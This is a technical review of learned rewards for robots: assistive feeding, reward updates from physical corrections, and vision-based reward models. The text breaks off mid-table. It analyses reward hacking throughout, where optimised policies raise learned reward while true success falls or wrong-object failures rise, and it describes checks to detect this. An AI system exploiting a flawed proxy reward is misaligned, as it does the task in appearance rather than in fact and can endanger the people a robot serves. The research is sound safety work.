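Penalising the robot for straying outside the training data, where the learned reward may be unreliable, made performance worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. They trained a classifier in advance to recognise unfamiliar states and actions, then reduced the learned reward according to the classifier's estimate of the divergence from the training data. They tested four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10.

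Their explanation is that the penalty gave the robot a second learned function to exploit. The classifier did not change during reinforcement learning, so the policy could move towards unfamiliar behaviour that the classifier wrongly labelled as familiar. Another possible reason is that the reference data included completely random motion, so a policy could stay close to the data and still flail.

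Similar penalties have worked elsewhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalised a policy for departing from the states and actions that a reasonable existing policy visits. They used a different measure of divergence, chi-squared, and proved that the penalised score gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty led to higher true reward in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in fine-tuning a language model, but none of these tasks involved a robot touching someone.

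The right penalty strength depends on the correlation r between the learned and true rewards under the existing policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives it as σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the learned reward. The penalty is 44% as strong at r = 0.9 as it would be with no correlation, and 14% as strong at r = 0.99. The designer of a feeding robot would have to estimate r without access to the true reward.

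Restricting the robot's actions could be safer than penalising it for straying. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) found cases in which the learned reward of a policy trained with a KL penalty kept rising while its true reward fell. When the policy could choose only actions that the dataset supported, the learned and true rewards moved together.

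Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons on trajectories from the latest policy. Tien and colleagues took ten such trajectories, compared them with each other and with the old data, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The learned reward still had a very low test error, and the policy still performed poorly. This was a preliminary test of a single schedule, so it doesn't rule out the approach. The feeding reward lacks comparisons that include a spoon behind the head, and this approach could in principle supply them.

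Even when repeatedly updating the reward works, the reward may be reliable only for the behaviour that one policy tried during training. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fail when it is used to train a new policy from scratch. This could matter if a manufacturer reuses a reward after changing the robot's arm or its learning algorithm, because the new policy may explore behaviour that the old one never tried.

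### From synthetic patients to real people

The basic failure also appears outside assistive robotics. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Because agents in the training data usually stop at the goal, still water predicts success. If the learned reward favours still water, an agent can maximise it by stopping anywhere. The same method on the same task learned the right goal in some training runs and the wrong one in others, so a designer who trains one reward that works may have been lucky. Hwang and colleagues cite the Tien study to justify collecting people's stated reasons along with their preferences.

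The failure rates in the simulations are a poor guide to how often real patients would experience these failures. The training data contained random flailing, which nobody would run next to a patient's face, so a real dataset might cover even fewer of the dangerous states. A real patient could also turn away or push the arm aside before the spoon got past their mouth, and might care about things that the simulator's formula leaves out, such as being startled. Human error can't explain the main failures, because the formula judged the comparisons without error. But the formula also answered instantly, whereas one person taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 145 hours to answer all 52,326.

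*Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is closer to practice. It adapted policies that could already feed, give a drink or scratch in Assistive Gym to three scripted users (neutral, cautious and impatient). The three users' rewards all penalised distance from the target, speed, force and spills, but with different weights. A network learned each reward from 5,000 comparisons per task and user. The table gives success rates for the neutral user, with the average learned reward in brackets.

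| Task | Original policy | Fine-tuned on the learned reward | Original policy kept, actions adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 92% (11.2) | 73% (45.6) | 88% (50.7) |
| Drinking | 79% (14.6) | 63% (41.2) | 74% (51.8) |
| Scratching | 71% (10.9) | 55% (43.3) | 67% (40.6) |

In all nine combinations of task and user, direct fine-tuning raised the learned reward and lowered the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points. This looks like reward exploitation, but some of the gain may be real, since Wang and colleagues do not report the scripted users' true scores. For example, a robot that moves more gently may also deliver less food.

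The last column suggests that the reward was not the only problem. It gives results for a method that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns to shift its actions towards what the user prefers. This method had a higher success rate than direct fine-tuning in all nine combinations and achieved a higher learned reward in eight. In those eight, direct fine-tuning failed to find a policy that was better both at the task and by the learned reward it was optimising.

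Wang and colleagues then had a real robot arm feed eight seated people, with an emergency switch within reach. Each person compared ten pairs of motions by the real arm and 190 pairs on video. The robot's policies were adapted to those answers in simulation, and the arm then fed the same person three times with each method. Participants rated the directly fine-tuned policy as more personal than the original but were about equally satisfied with both. The fine-tuned policy moved more slowly for cautious people, for example, but sometimes left the spoon too far from the mouth.

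Stopping short inconveniences the person but does not injure them. However, each method had only 24 trials in total, and a dangerous movement that occurred in one trial in 20 would have a 29% chance of never appearing in 24 independent trials. Any exploitation of the learned reward would also have become part of the robot's policy before the person could react to it, because the robot optimised that reward in simulation.

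## Learning from a person's push when the robot lacks the right feature

Unlike the simulated patients in the feeding experiments, a real person can push the spoon away, and the robot can treat that push as evidence that its reward is wrong. But if the reward has no feature for what the person objects to, the robot may learn the wrong thing from the push. In the user studies below, people pushed real robot arms that carried cups or placed small objects, and none of the arms fed, washed or dressed anyone.

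### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe how an arm can update its reward from a push while it is still moving:

1. The arm follows the path that scores highest under its current weights. Its controller acts like a spring, so a person can push the arm off that path.
2. When someone pushes, the robot calculates a bent path, equal to the planned path + μ·A⁻¹·U. U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros for every other moment. A⁻¹ spreads the force smoothly over the neighbouring points and keeps both ends of the path fixed, and μ sets how far the path bends.
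3. The robot adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent path.
4. It shifts the weights in proportion to the difference, then plans a new path.

The update rule is

new weights = old weights + α·[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Φ is the list of feature totals for a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the bent path stays farther from the person than the planned path, the robot increases the weight on distance to the person.

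The rule follows from the noisily rational model. The robot assumes that the person wants the bent path to score well but also wants to push as little as possible, and that the true weights are probably close to its initial ones, w₀. The exact probability requires a sum over all possible paths, which the robot approximates using the planned path alone. The most probable weights w are then those that maximise

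w·ΔΦ − |w − w₀|²/(2α)

where ΔΦ is the feature difference added up over all pushes so far. The person's dislike of effort does not depend on the weights, so it drops out. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₀ + α·ΔΦ, which is the update rule.

When a push changes a feature in the robot's model, this rule updates the weight on that feature without checking whether any set of weights would explain the push well.

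The robot could instead change its path without updating its weights, but that affects the motion only near the push. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot that updated its weights learned to keep a cup away from a laptop after four corrections, while one that changed only its path needed more. New weights also apply to things the arm has not reached yet, so a push away from one obstacle makes the robot keep clear of the next, but any error in the weights carries over too.

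Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a real seven-joint arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. For comparison, participants also used an arm that yielded to pushes but always returned to its original path. When the arm learned from pushes, participants used less force, pushed for less time and got a path closer to the intended one. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the arm that didn't learn, but they found it no more predictable. In every task, the robot already had the feature that needed correcting.

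### Updating one feature at a time

Someone who presses a cup towards the table will often tilt it slightly too, and the rule above then changes the weight on tilt as well. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) assume that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot finds the feature i with the largest change, ignoring its sign, and updates only that weight:

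new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α·ΔΦᵢ

All other weights stay the same. The features must be on a common scale for this comparison to be fair. A person can still correct several features by pushing several times.

Losey and colleagues tested this on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body. When the robot updated all its weights at once, it learned a false preference about distance to the person, which the person then had to correct. The person intervened in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated one feature at a time. The two rules performed identically when the pushes were perfect.

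Results were more mixed when 12 people corrected a real robot arm. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method kept the tilt weight more accurate but the height weight less accurate. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. The researchers found no significant difference in how long or how hard people pushed.

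### A push credited to the wrong feature

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is trying to change. Suppose instead that its reward covers only the cup's tilt (weight −4) and its height above the table (weight −1). These weights are invented, and each feature is scaled from 0 to 1. The arm is about to carry hot coffee past a seated person's face, and the person pushes the arm away and slightly upwards.

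| Feature | In the robot's reward? | Planned path | Bent path | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the cup | Yes | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Height above the table | Yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Distance to the face | No | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

With α = 10, the weight on tilt moves from −4 to −3.8 and the weight on height from −1 to +1. The robot now favours carrying the cup high. Distance to the face changed most, but the robot has no weight for it. Updating one feature at a time would leave tilt at −4 and still move height to +1.

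On its next trip, the robot can choose between two paths. In the true reward, tilt and height have their original weights, and distance to the face has a weight of +3.

| | Low path, far from the face | High path, close to the face |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Height | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Distance to the face | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Learned reward before the push | **−0.70** | −1.30 |
| Learned reward after the push | −0.08 | **0.52** |
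| True reward | **1.10** | −1.00 |

Before the push, the robot would have taken the low path, which is the better one. Now it takes the high path and carries the coffee closer to the person's face than it did on the trip when they pushed it away.

Further pushes may not fix this. If the person next pushes the cup down and away, the weight on height falls again, and the robot still learns nothing about their face. Bobu and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone tried to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was height above the table. The robot needlessly changed its weight on height, and its path oscillated.

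### Comparing a push with the easiest one

If the person had only wanted the cup higher, they could have pushed it straight up. A mostly sideways push raises it inefficiently, which suggests that they wanted something else. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and developed it further in 2020.

The robot first works out the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount. It then estimates the rationality coefficient for that push, instead of assuming a fixed value:

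β = k / [2λ·(|u|² − |u\*|²)]

Here u is the push, measured as the turning forces it produces at the arm's joints, and u\* is the smallest push with the same effect on the feature. The number of these forces, one per joint, is k, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. The closer u is to u\*, the higher β is. The robot calculates β separately for each feature, because people tend to change several features by accident.

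For example, suppose the push has only two directions, so that k = 2, and λ = 1. The person pushes with 8 units of force sideways and 4 upwards, and only the upward part raises the cup. Then |u|² is 80 and |u\*|² is 16, so the wasted effort is 64 and β is about 0.016. If the sideways force is 1 unit instead of 8, the wasted effort falls to 1 and β rises to 1.

The robot also needs to know which values of β count as low. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature with a single push on a real arm. They then calculated β as if the robot had that feature, and again as if it lacked it. Without the feature, β was close to zero. With it, β was higher on average but varied widely. From these two distributions, Bayes' rule gives a probability p that a new push concerns something the robot can represent. The update becomes, in slightly simplified form,

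new weights = old weights + α·p·[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

The full version also adjusts p based on how well the new feature values fit the updated weights. If p is 1, the rule is the same as the original, and if p is 0, the robot learns nothing.

Suppose a β of 0.016 is nine times as likely when the robot lacks the feature as when it has it. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, p is 0.1. The weight on height then moves only from −1 to −0.8, and the robot still chooses the low path on its next trip.

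### A study with 12 people

Bobu and colleagues tested the scaled update in a user study with 12 participants, in which a real robot arm took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants did every task with both the original and the scaled update, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed them the path to aim for so that everyone taught the same true reward.

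| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured as the gap between the features of the actual and ideal paths | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights moved in total during learning | No significant difference | Less with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) |

(The p-values in the table are measures of statistical significance and have nothing to do with the p in the update rule.)

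Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled update, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This is roughly as expected, because the method only stops the robot from learning something false, and a robot with no feature for tilt still can't learn to keep a cup upright.

The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and the pushes used to calibrate β came from similar tasks on the same model of arm. The calibration might not carry over to a frail person pushing away a feeding robot.

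### Where the effort estimate fails

A low β shows only that the push was inefficient. The robot may lack the feature the person cares about, the person may have pushed clumsily, or they may have had no easier option. The smallest push is calculated from the arm alone, without considering what the person can reach. Someone in a wheelchair who can touch the arm only from one side may have to push it sideways to raise it, and the robot would then discount a correction it could have learned from.

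Bobu and colleagues also estimated β for demonstrations and found a similar problem. They asked 12 people to guide an arm while keeping a cup close to the table. Most lowered the cup gradually, but the best path under the robot's reward went down at once and stayed low. The robot had the right feature, and the demonstrations from all 12 people together identified it clearly, but a single demonstration did not.

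The opposite error also occurred. Participants moved the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation it could represent. From another, some of the paths also kept clear of a laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were avoiding the laptop. The same could happen with the coffee. If the person's hand is under the cup and they push it almost straight up to get it away from their face, the push is an efficient way to raise the cup, so the robot would learn the wrong lesson almost in full.

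The formula also gives harder pushes a lower β. A push of 4 units upwards and 1 sideways gives a β of 1. The same push with four times the force wastes 16 times as much effort, so β falls to about 0.06. Someone alarmed by hot coffee near their face is likely to push hard, so even a robot with the right feature may learn less from that push than from a gentle one in the same direction.

Bobu and colleagues suggest two responses to a push the robot cannot explain. An assistive robot working close to a person might dismiss the push and carry on with its task, while a robot sharing a task with someone might stop and ask. Dismissing the push protects the weights, but it could be dangerous here because the arm returns to its planned path past the person's face once they let go.

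The robot can decide separately what to learn from a push and how to move in response. Even when an unexplained push is a poor reason to change the weights, the robot has good reason to stop, or to stay where the person has put the arm. The robot could then ask what was wrong, or the person could teach it the missing feature. However, a robot that stops at every clumsy push would be tiresome for someone with a tremor, and stopping isn't always safe, for example when a spoon is in someone's mouth. But when the robot is holding a cup of hot coffee near a face, stopping unnecessarily is probably much less harmful than ignoring a warning.

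Repeated pushes could help distinguish clumsiness from a missing feature. Errors from clumsiness should vary from one push to the next, whereas a missing feature should lead to unexplained pushes in the same direction or near the same place. The update rule treats each push as independent evidence about the weights, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) considers how several pushes are connected.

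### What the timing of a push reveals

The timing of a push is also evidence. If the cup stayed at the same height for two seconds while it approached the person's face, height is a poor explanation for why they pushed at that moment.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied timing in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. From each correction they built two kinds of comparison. For the time before the correction, they assumed that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. They also tried assuming that it first improved and then got worse. For the time after the correction, they assumed that the person's path was better than the rest of the robot's plan.

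A small neural network learned from these comparisons to score each moment of the motion. Nobody can observe how a person values each moment, so the researchers tested the scores indirectly, by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon the person would intervene. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Comparisons used for learning | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
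|---|---|---|
| Before: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: better, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |
| After: the two paths compared point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| After: the two paths compared as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |

How people corrected the robot was most informative about their goal, and the behaviour before the correction was most informative about when they would step in. A model that combined the best version of each did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. A weighted sum was much worse than the network at inferring the goal, with an error of 1.57 instead of 0.07 for the point-by-point comparisons.

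These scores have not yet been used to control a robot, so the study does not show that timing reduces the number of corrections people need to make. It also did not test missing features. In principle, a robot could detect a missing feature by checking whether anything it measures was getting worse before the push. If nothing was, the person may have been reacting to something outside the robot's reward.

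### How people's expectations affect their corrections

Wang and Fitzgerald took their data from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, although that paper reports 60 participants rather than 120. Each participant watched an arm make 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and could take hold of it at any time. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed script. A competent robot was scripted to succeed in 75% of attempts and an incompetent one in 25%. The robot's motion was direct, *legible* (exaggerated to make its goal obvious early) or misleading.

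| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of the path remaining at the correction (legible motion) | 16% | 4% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, though the researchers had expected them to trust it and step in later. Perhaps people expected more of the competent robot and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed.

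The timing of a push therefore depends on both the robot's record and its current behavior. A robot that ignores its record could infer that a person is unconcerned when the person actually has low expectations of it. Wang and Fitzgerald excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the planned motion, which probably removed many corrections of incompetent robots. Their results may not apply to people who wait until near the end of a motion to push.

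The 2025 experiment is also relevant to the effort estimate, which assumes that people push no harder than they need to. Greater effort was only weakly associated with more precise corrections. When the robot was incompetent, the association was weaker with legible motion than with direct motion. The analysis treated corrections from the same person as independent, which may make these results look more certain than they are.

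A robot might also treat the absence of a push as approval. The incompetent robot was going to fail in 48 of its 64 trials. At the rates in the table, people would have left about five of those failures uncorrected, along with nearly all 16 successes, so about a quarter of the uncorrected motions would have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% and 7.1%, which are hard to reconcile with their other figures. With either set of numbers, a robot that treats every uncorrected motion as approved would learn that some of its failures were acceptable.

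## Reward models that judge a robot from video

A robot that learns from pushes needs an attentive person beside it. A *visual reward model* is a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction, so a developer can train a robot on thousands of attempts without anyone watching them. The robots trained in the experiments below handled objects such as drawers, cubes and lids, but did not touch people.

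### From camera images to a score

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define such a model as a function

R(o1, ..., oT; c) → r1, ..., rT

Each o is what the cameras record at one moment, c is the instruction, and each r is the score for that moment.

Existing models differ in what their scores mean. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) takes eight frames of a video and, for each frame, estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two shows the task done better. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) gives a whole attempt one score, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) trains separate networks to estimate progress, to detect completion and to pick the frame that is closer to the goal.

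All three teams started from Qwen3-VL, a family of *vision-language models*, which are networks trained on large amounts of images and text. Their reward models may therefore share some blind spots.

The easiest way to label training videos is by elapsed time. If a successful attempt lasts T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T. This needs no human annotator, but it treats everything the robot did before succeeding as progress. It also gives no sensible label for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall.

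Comparisons make failed attempts usable. Robometer learns which of two videos better fulfils the instruction, so a failure needs no progress label as long as there is a success to compare it with. Developers also make artificial failures out of successful videos:

- They play part of the video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.
- They cut the video short, so that the task is unfinished.
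- They keep the video and change the instruction. A robot that puts a pepper in a pot has partly succeeded if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and has failed completely if it was to clean the pot.

These alterations cut the average error of the smaller of the two models that Lee and colleagues trained from 1.45 points to 0.85 on the five-point scale. Real failures also help. Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding failed attempts gave 0.64.

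But an altered success contains no new physical event. If nothing spilled in the original video, nothing spills in the reversed or shortened one.

### Two uses for the score

The first use is *fine-tuning*, in which a robot that has already learned a task from demonstrations improves through reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues did this on a real arm, its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, and it learned to avoid some earlier errors, such as collisions and moving the wrong object. With the larger RoboReward model, a different arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%. It reached 75% when a person judged each attempt instead.

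A developer can also use the score while the robot is working, without changing the policy. The policy generates several short sequences of actions, a second model predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted score.

Picking the highest-scoring of several proposals is also optimisation, even though nothing is trained. Suppose one proposal in 100 is a harmful motion that the reward model scores above everything else. A robot that considers one proposal at a time makes that motion 1% of the time. This rises to 5% if it picks the best of five, and to 53% if it picks the best of 75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines this risk with up to 75 proposals and with deliberately faulty predictions of their outcomes. Its simulated tasks include human-robot interaction and keeping clear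 of a hand.

### Scores that rise through a collision

Developers often test a visual reward model by checking whether its score rises steadily during successful videos, but a model that only tracked elapsed time would pass that test perfectly. Tian and colleagues instead compared reward models with human judgements of real robots. They used data from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at many sites run policies on robot arms without knowing which policies they are, and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

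They tested three models. ReWiND was trained on successful videos and altered copies of them, GVL prompted GPT-5 to analyse the frames, and Dopamine was a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. They took every pair of attempts at the same task that the evaluator had scored differently and checked whether each model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator did. Random guessing would match the evaluator on 50% of pairs.

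| Task | Agreement with the human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

The object's final position shows most of what matters in a pick-and-place task. Attempts at tool use differ more in how the robot did the task, such as whether it touched something it should have avoided.

The models do worse there because they rely too heavily on visible movement towards the goal. In one video, a two-armed robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some missed the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

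Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use. For tool use, the model also needed an example of how the score should change from moment to moment. Nobody had labelled the videos that finely, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. This improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the gains could be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

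### Why failure data is scarce

Robot failures take time to produce and can break the robot or its surroundings, whereas text that contains errors or insults takes almost no effort to produce. Developers who train robots to imitate experts also tend to discard failed attempts. The main public collection of robot data, Open X-Embodiment, consists almost entirely of successes, and companies that operate fleets of robots rarely publish their robots' failures.

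Tian and colleagues mostly ask developers to keep and share data from failures that already happen during testing and routine work. They also want to supplement these with failures produced by simulators and video generators. Developers of robots that touch people would have to rely more on these artificial failures, since they can't deliberately injure people to collect examples.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used only successful demonstrations to correct a reward model. They first trained a simulated robot using an ordinary vision-language model to judge success. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. They then had a second model rewrite the first model's instructions until its judgments matched three successful demonstrations, in which every moment before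 completion counted as a failure. For a task of moving a can, false reports of success fell from 26.1% to zero, although the model now missed 31.2% of real successes. Policies trained with the new instructions did better, including on a real arm that put a lid on a pot. The method can correct premature reports of success, but it can't teach the model that a collision is bad, because the demonstrations contain none.

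### Objections to collecting more failures

Tian and colleagues argue that vision-language models need more examples of accidents, even though they have already seen many online, because that footage rarely shows a robot and comes without a person's judgement of which behaviour to penalise. Their results support this, since GPT-5 overrated the collision despite its broad training.

Others attribute the errors to missing sensor data, since cameras cannot record force, touch or temperature. Tian and colleagues agree that this is a real limit, but point out that people could judge these attempts correctly without such data, so its absence can't fully explain the errors. Their argument is convincing for a lid that hits a bowl, but much less so for a robot pulling a sleeve over an elbow, where someone watching might not see the problem either. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of robot safety, treats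 human labels of its videos as a consistency check rather than as the truth, because brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see.

A third proposal is to have the reward model output an uncertainty estimate with each score, and to distrust scores with high uncertainty. These estimates are hard to check. A developer who has only examples of success can't measure how often the model produces false positives, which are failures that score like successes. This objection seems only partly right to me. The estimates could still flag a scene unlike any in the training data, but a collision in the middle of an otherwise ordinary video may not look unfamiliar.

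The last objection is that developers should write rewards they can verify. They could use signal temporal logic, for example, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "the lid never comes within 2 cm of the bowl". Such rules are easier to inspect than learned rewards and need less data. Tian and colleagues reply that these rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world, and expect them to work alongside learned rewards. That combination may suit tasks that involve contact with people, because a limit on force is easy to write as a rule, while "wash the arm properly" is not.

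### When success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is easier to miss than the one in the can-moving experiments, which a developer would have noticed by measuring true success. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead, which the researchers call a *wrong-object failure*.

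They fine-tuned this policy for 5,040 attempts per training run, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. Other runs used other rewards, including the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
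|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs in the main comparison raised both outcomes. The small increase in the last row could be due to chance. The task and training method were the same in every row, so the learned rewards must have caused the difference.

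The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of 120 trials before fine-tuning to 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. The failure rates under the two rewards differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rates also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

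Robometer looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure of the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But 83% of the failures were attempts that achieved little, and those were easy to recognise. The overall figure is a weighted average:

0.83 × 91.4% + 0.17 × 53.9% = 85.0%

The second term addresses wrong-object failures, where Robometer did barely better than guessing. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. An instruction to pick up a cup brought every score close to zero. The model therefore responds to the kind of task, but not to which drawer the instruction names.

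Lee and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on unseen videos and the success of policies trained on it. The drawer-task result is compatible with this finding because success rose there too, and a correlation with success doesn't show what kinds of failures remain.

### Why both outcomes grow

An idealised version of fine-tuning explains the pattern. Let p0(x) be the probability of behaviour x before training and p(x) its probability afterwards. Training picks the p that maximises

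Σ p(x)·r(x) − κ·Σ p(x)·ln[p(x)/p0(x)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the initial policy, and κ sets how much the training discourages change. At the best p, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to p(x) must be the same for every x:

r(x) − κ·ln[p(x)/p0(x)] − κ = constant

Solving for p(x), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

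p(x) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/κ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p0(x)·exp(r(x)/κ) over all behaviours. This is the noisily rational formula with 1/κ in place of β, except that each option starts from its own probability.

The drawer task has three outcomes. The example below uses rounded starting rates and average scores from the experiment, and assumes all attempts with the same outcome get the same score.

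| Outcome | Score | Before training | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 29% | 47% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 48% | 19% |

Setting κ = 0.5 multiplies the three starting rates by exp(1.28) = 3.60, exp(1.22) = 3.39 and exp(0.36) = 1.43. The products are then divided by their sum, 2.07. Success scores higher than the wrong drawer, but the rates of both rise because both replace other failures.

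When κ is large, the formula is approximately

p(outcome) ≈ p0(outcome)·[1 + (its average score − the overall average score)/κ]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, which is 0.32 here. It doesn't have to outscore success.

If the wrong drawer scored slightly higher than success, stronger optimisation would eventually reverse the gains. With the two scores swapped, success still rises to 28% at κ = 0.5, but under the stronger optimisation of κ = 0.01 it falls to 6%, while the wrong drawer reaches 94%. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler version of the experiment, in which training could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

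Fine-tuning can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, which the formula cannot predict. Reweighting the 512 initial attempts by their individual scores gave estimated increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual increases across all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's behaviour, a developer can apply it before any fine-tuning:

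1. Run the initial policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The last step takes some judgement because the right comparison depends on what the failure replaces. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the overall average. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube beside it. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the red cube, and those two outcomes had to be compared with each other.

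Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks when a near-red decoy was in that position, but not in two other arrangements. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in that position and fell from 18% to zero in the other two arrangements.

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of them before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run. However, the nine studies cover only two tasks and several share an initial policy, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests. The check also works only for failures that somebody has thought to label. A developer who had not considered the upper drawer would have grouped those attempts with the other failures and seen nothing unusual.

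### Re-rendering the scene

Limiting how far training moves the policy from its starting point doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily with that distance. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer doesn't solve it either, because Robometer gives the correct and incorrect instructions nearly the same score.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each simulated attempt, they restored the scene to its state at each of the eight frames, moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer closed again, and the attempt received little reward.

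| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing attempts | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
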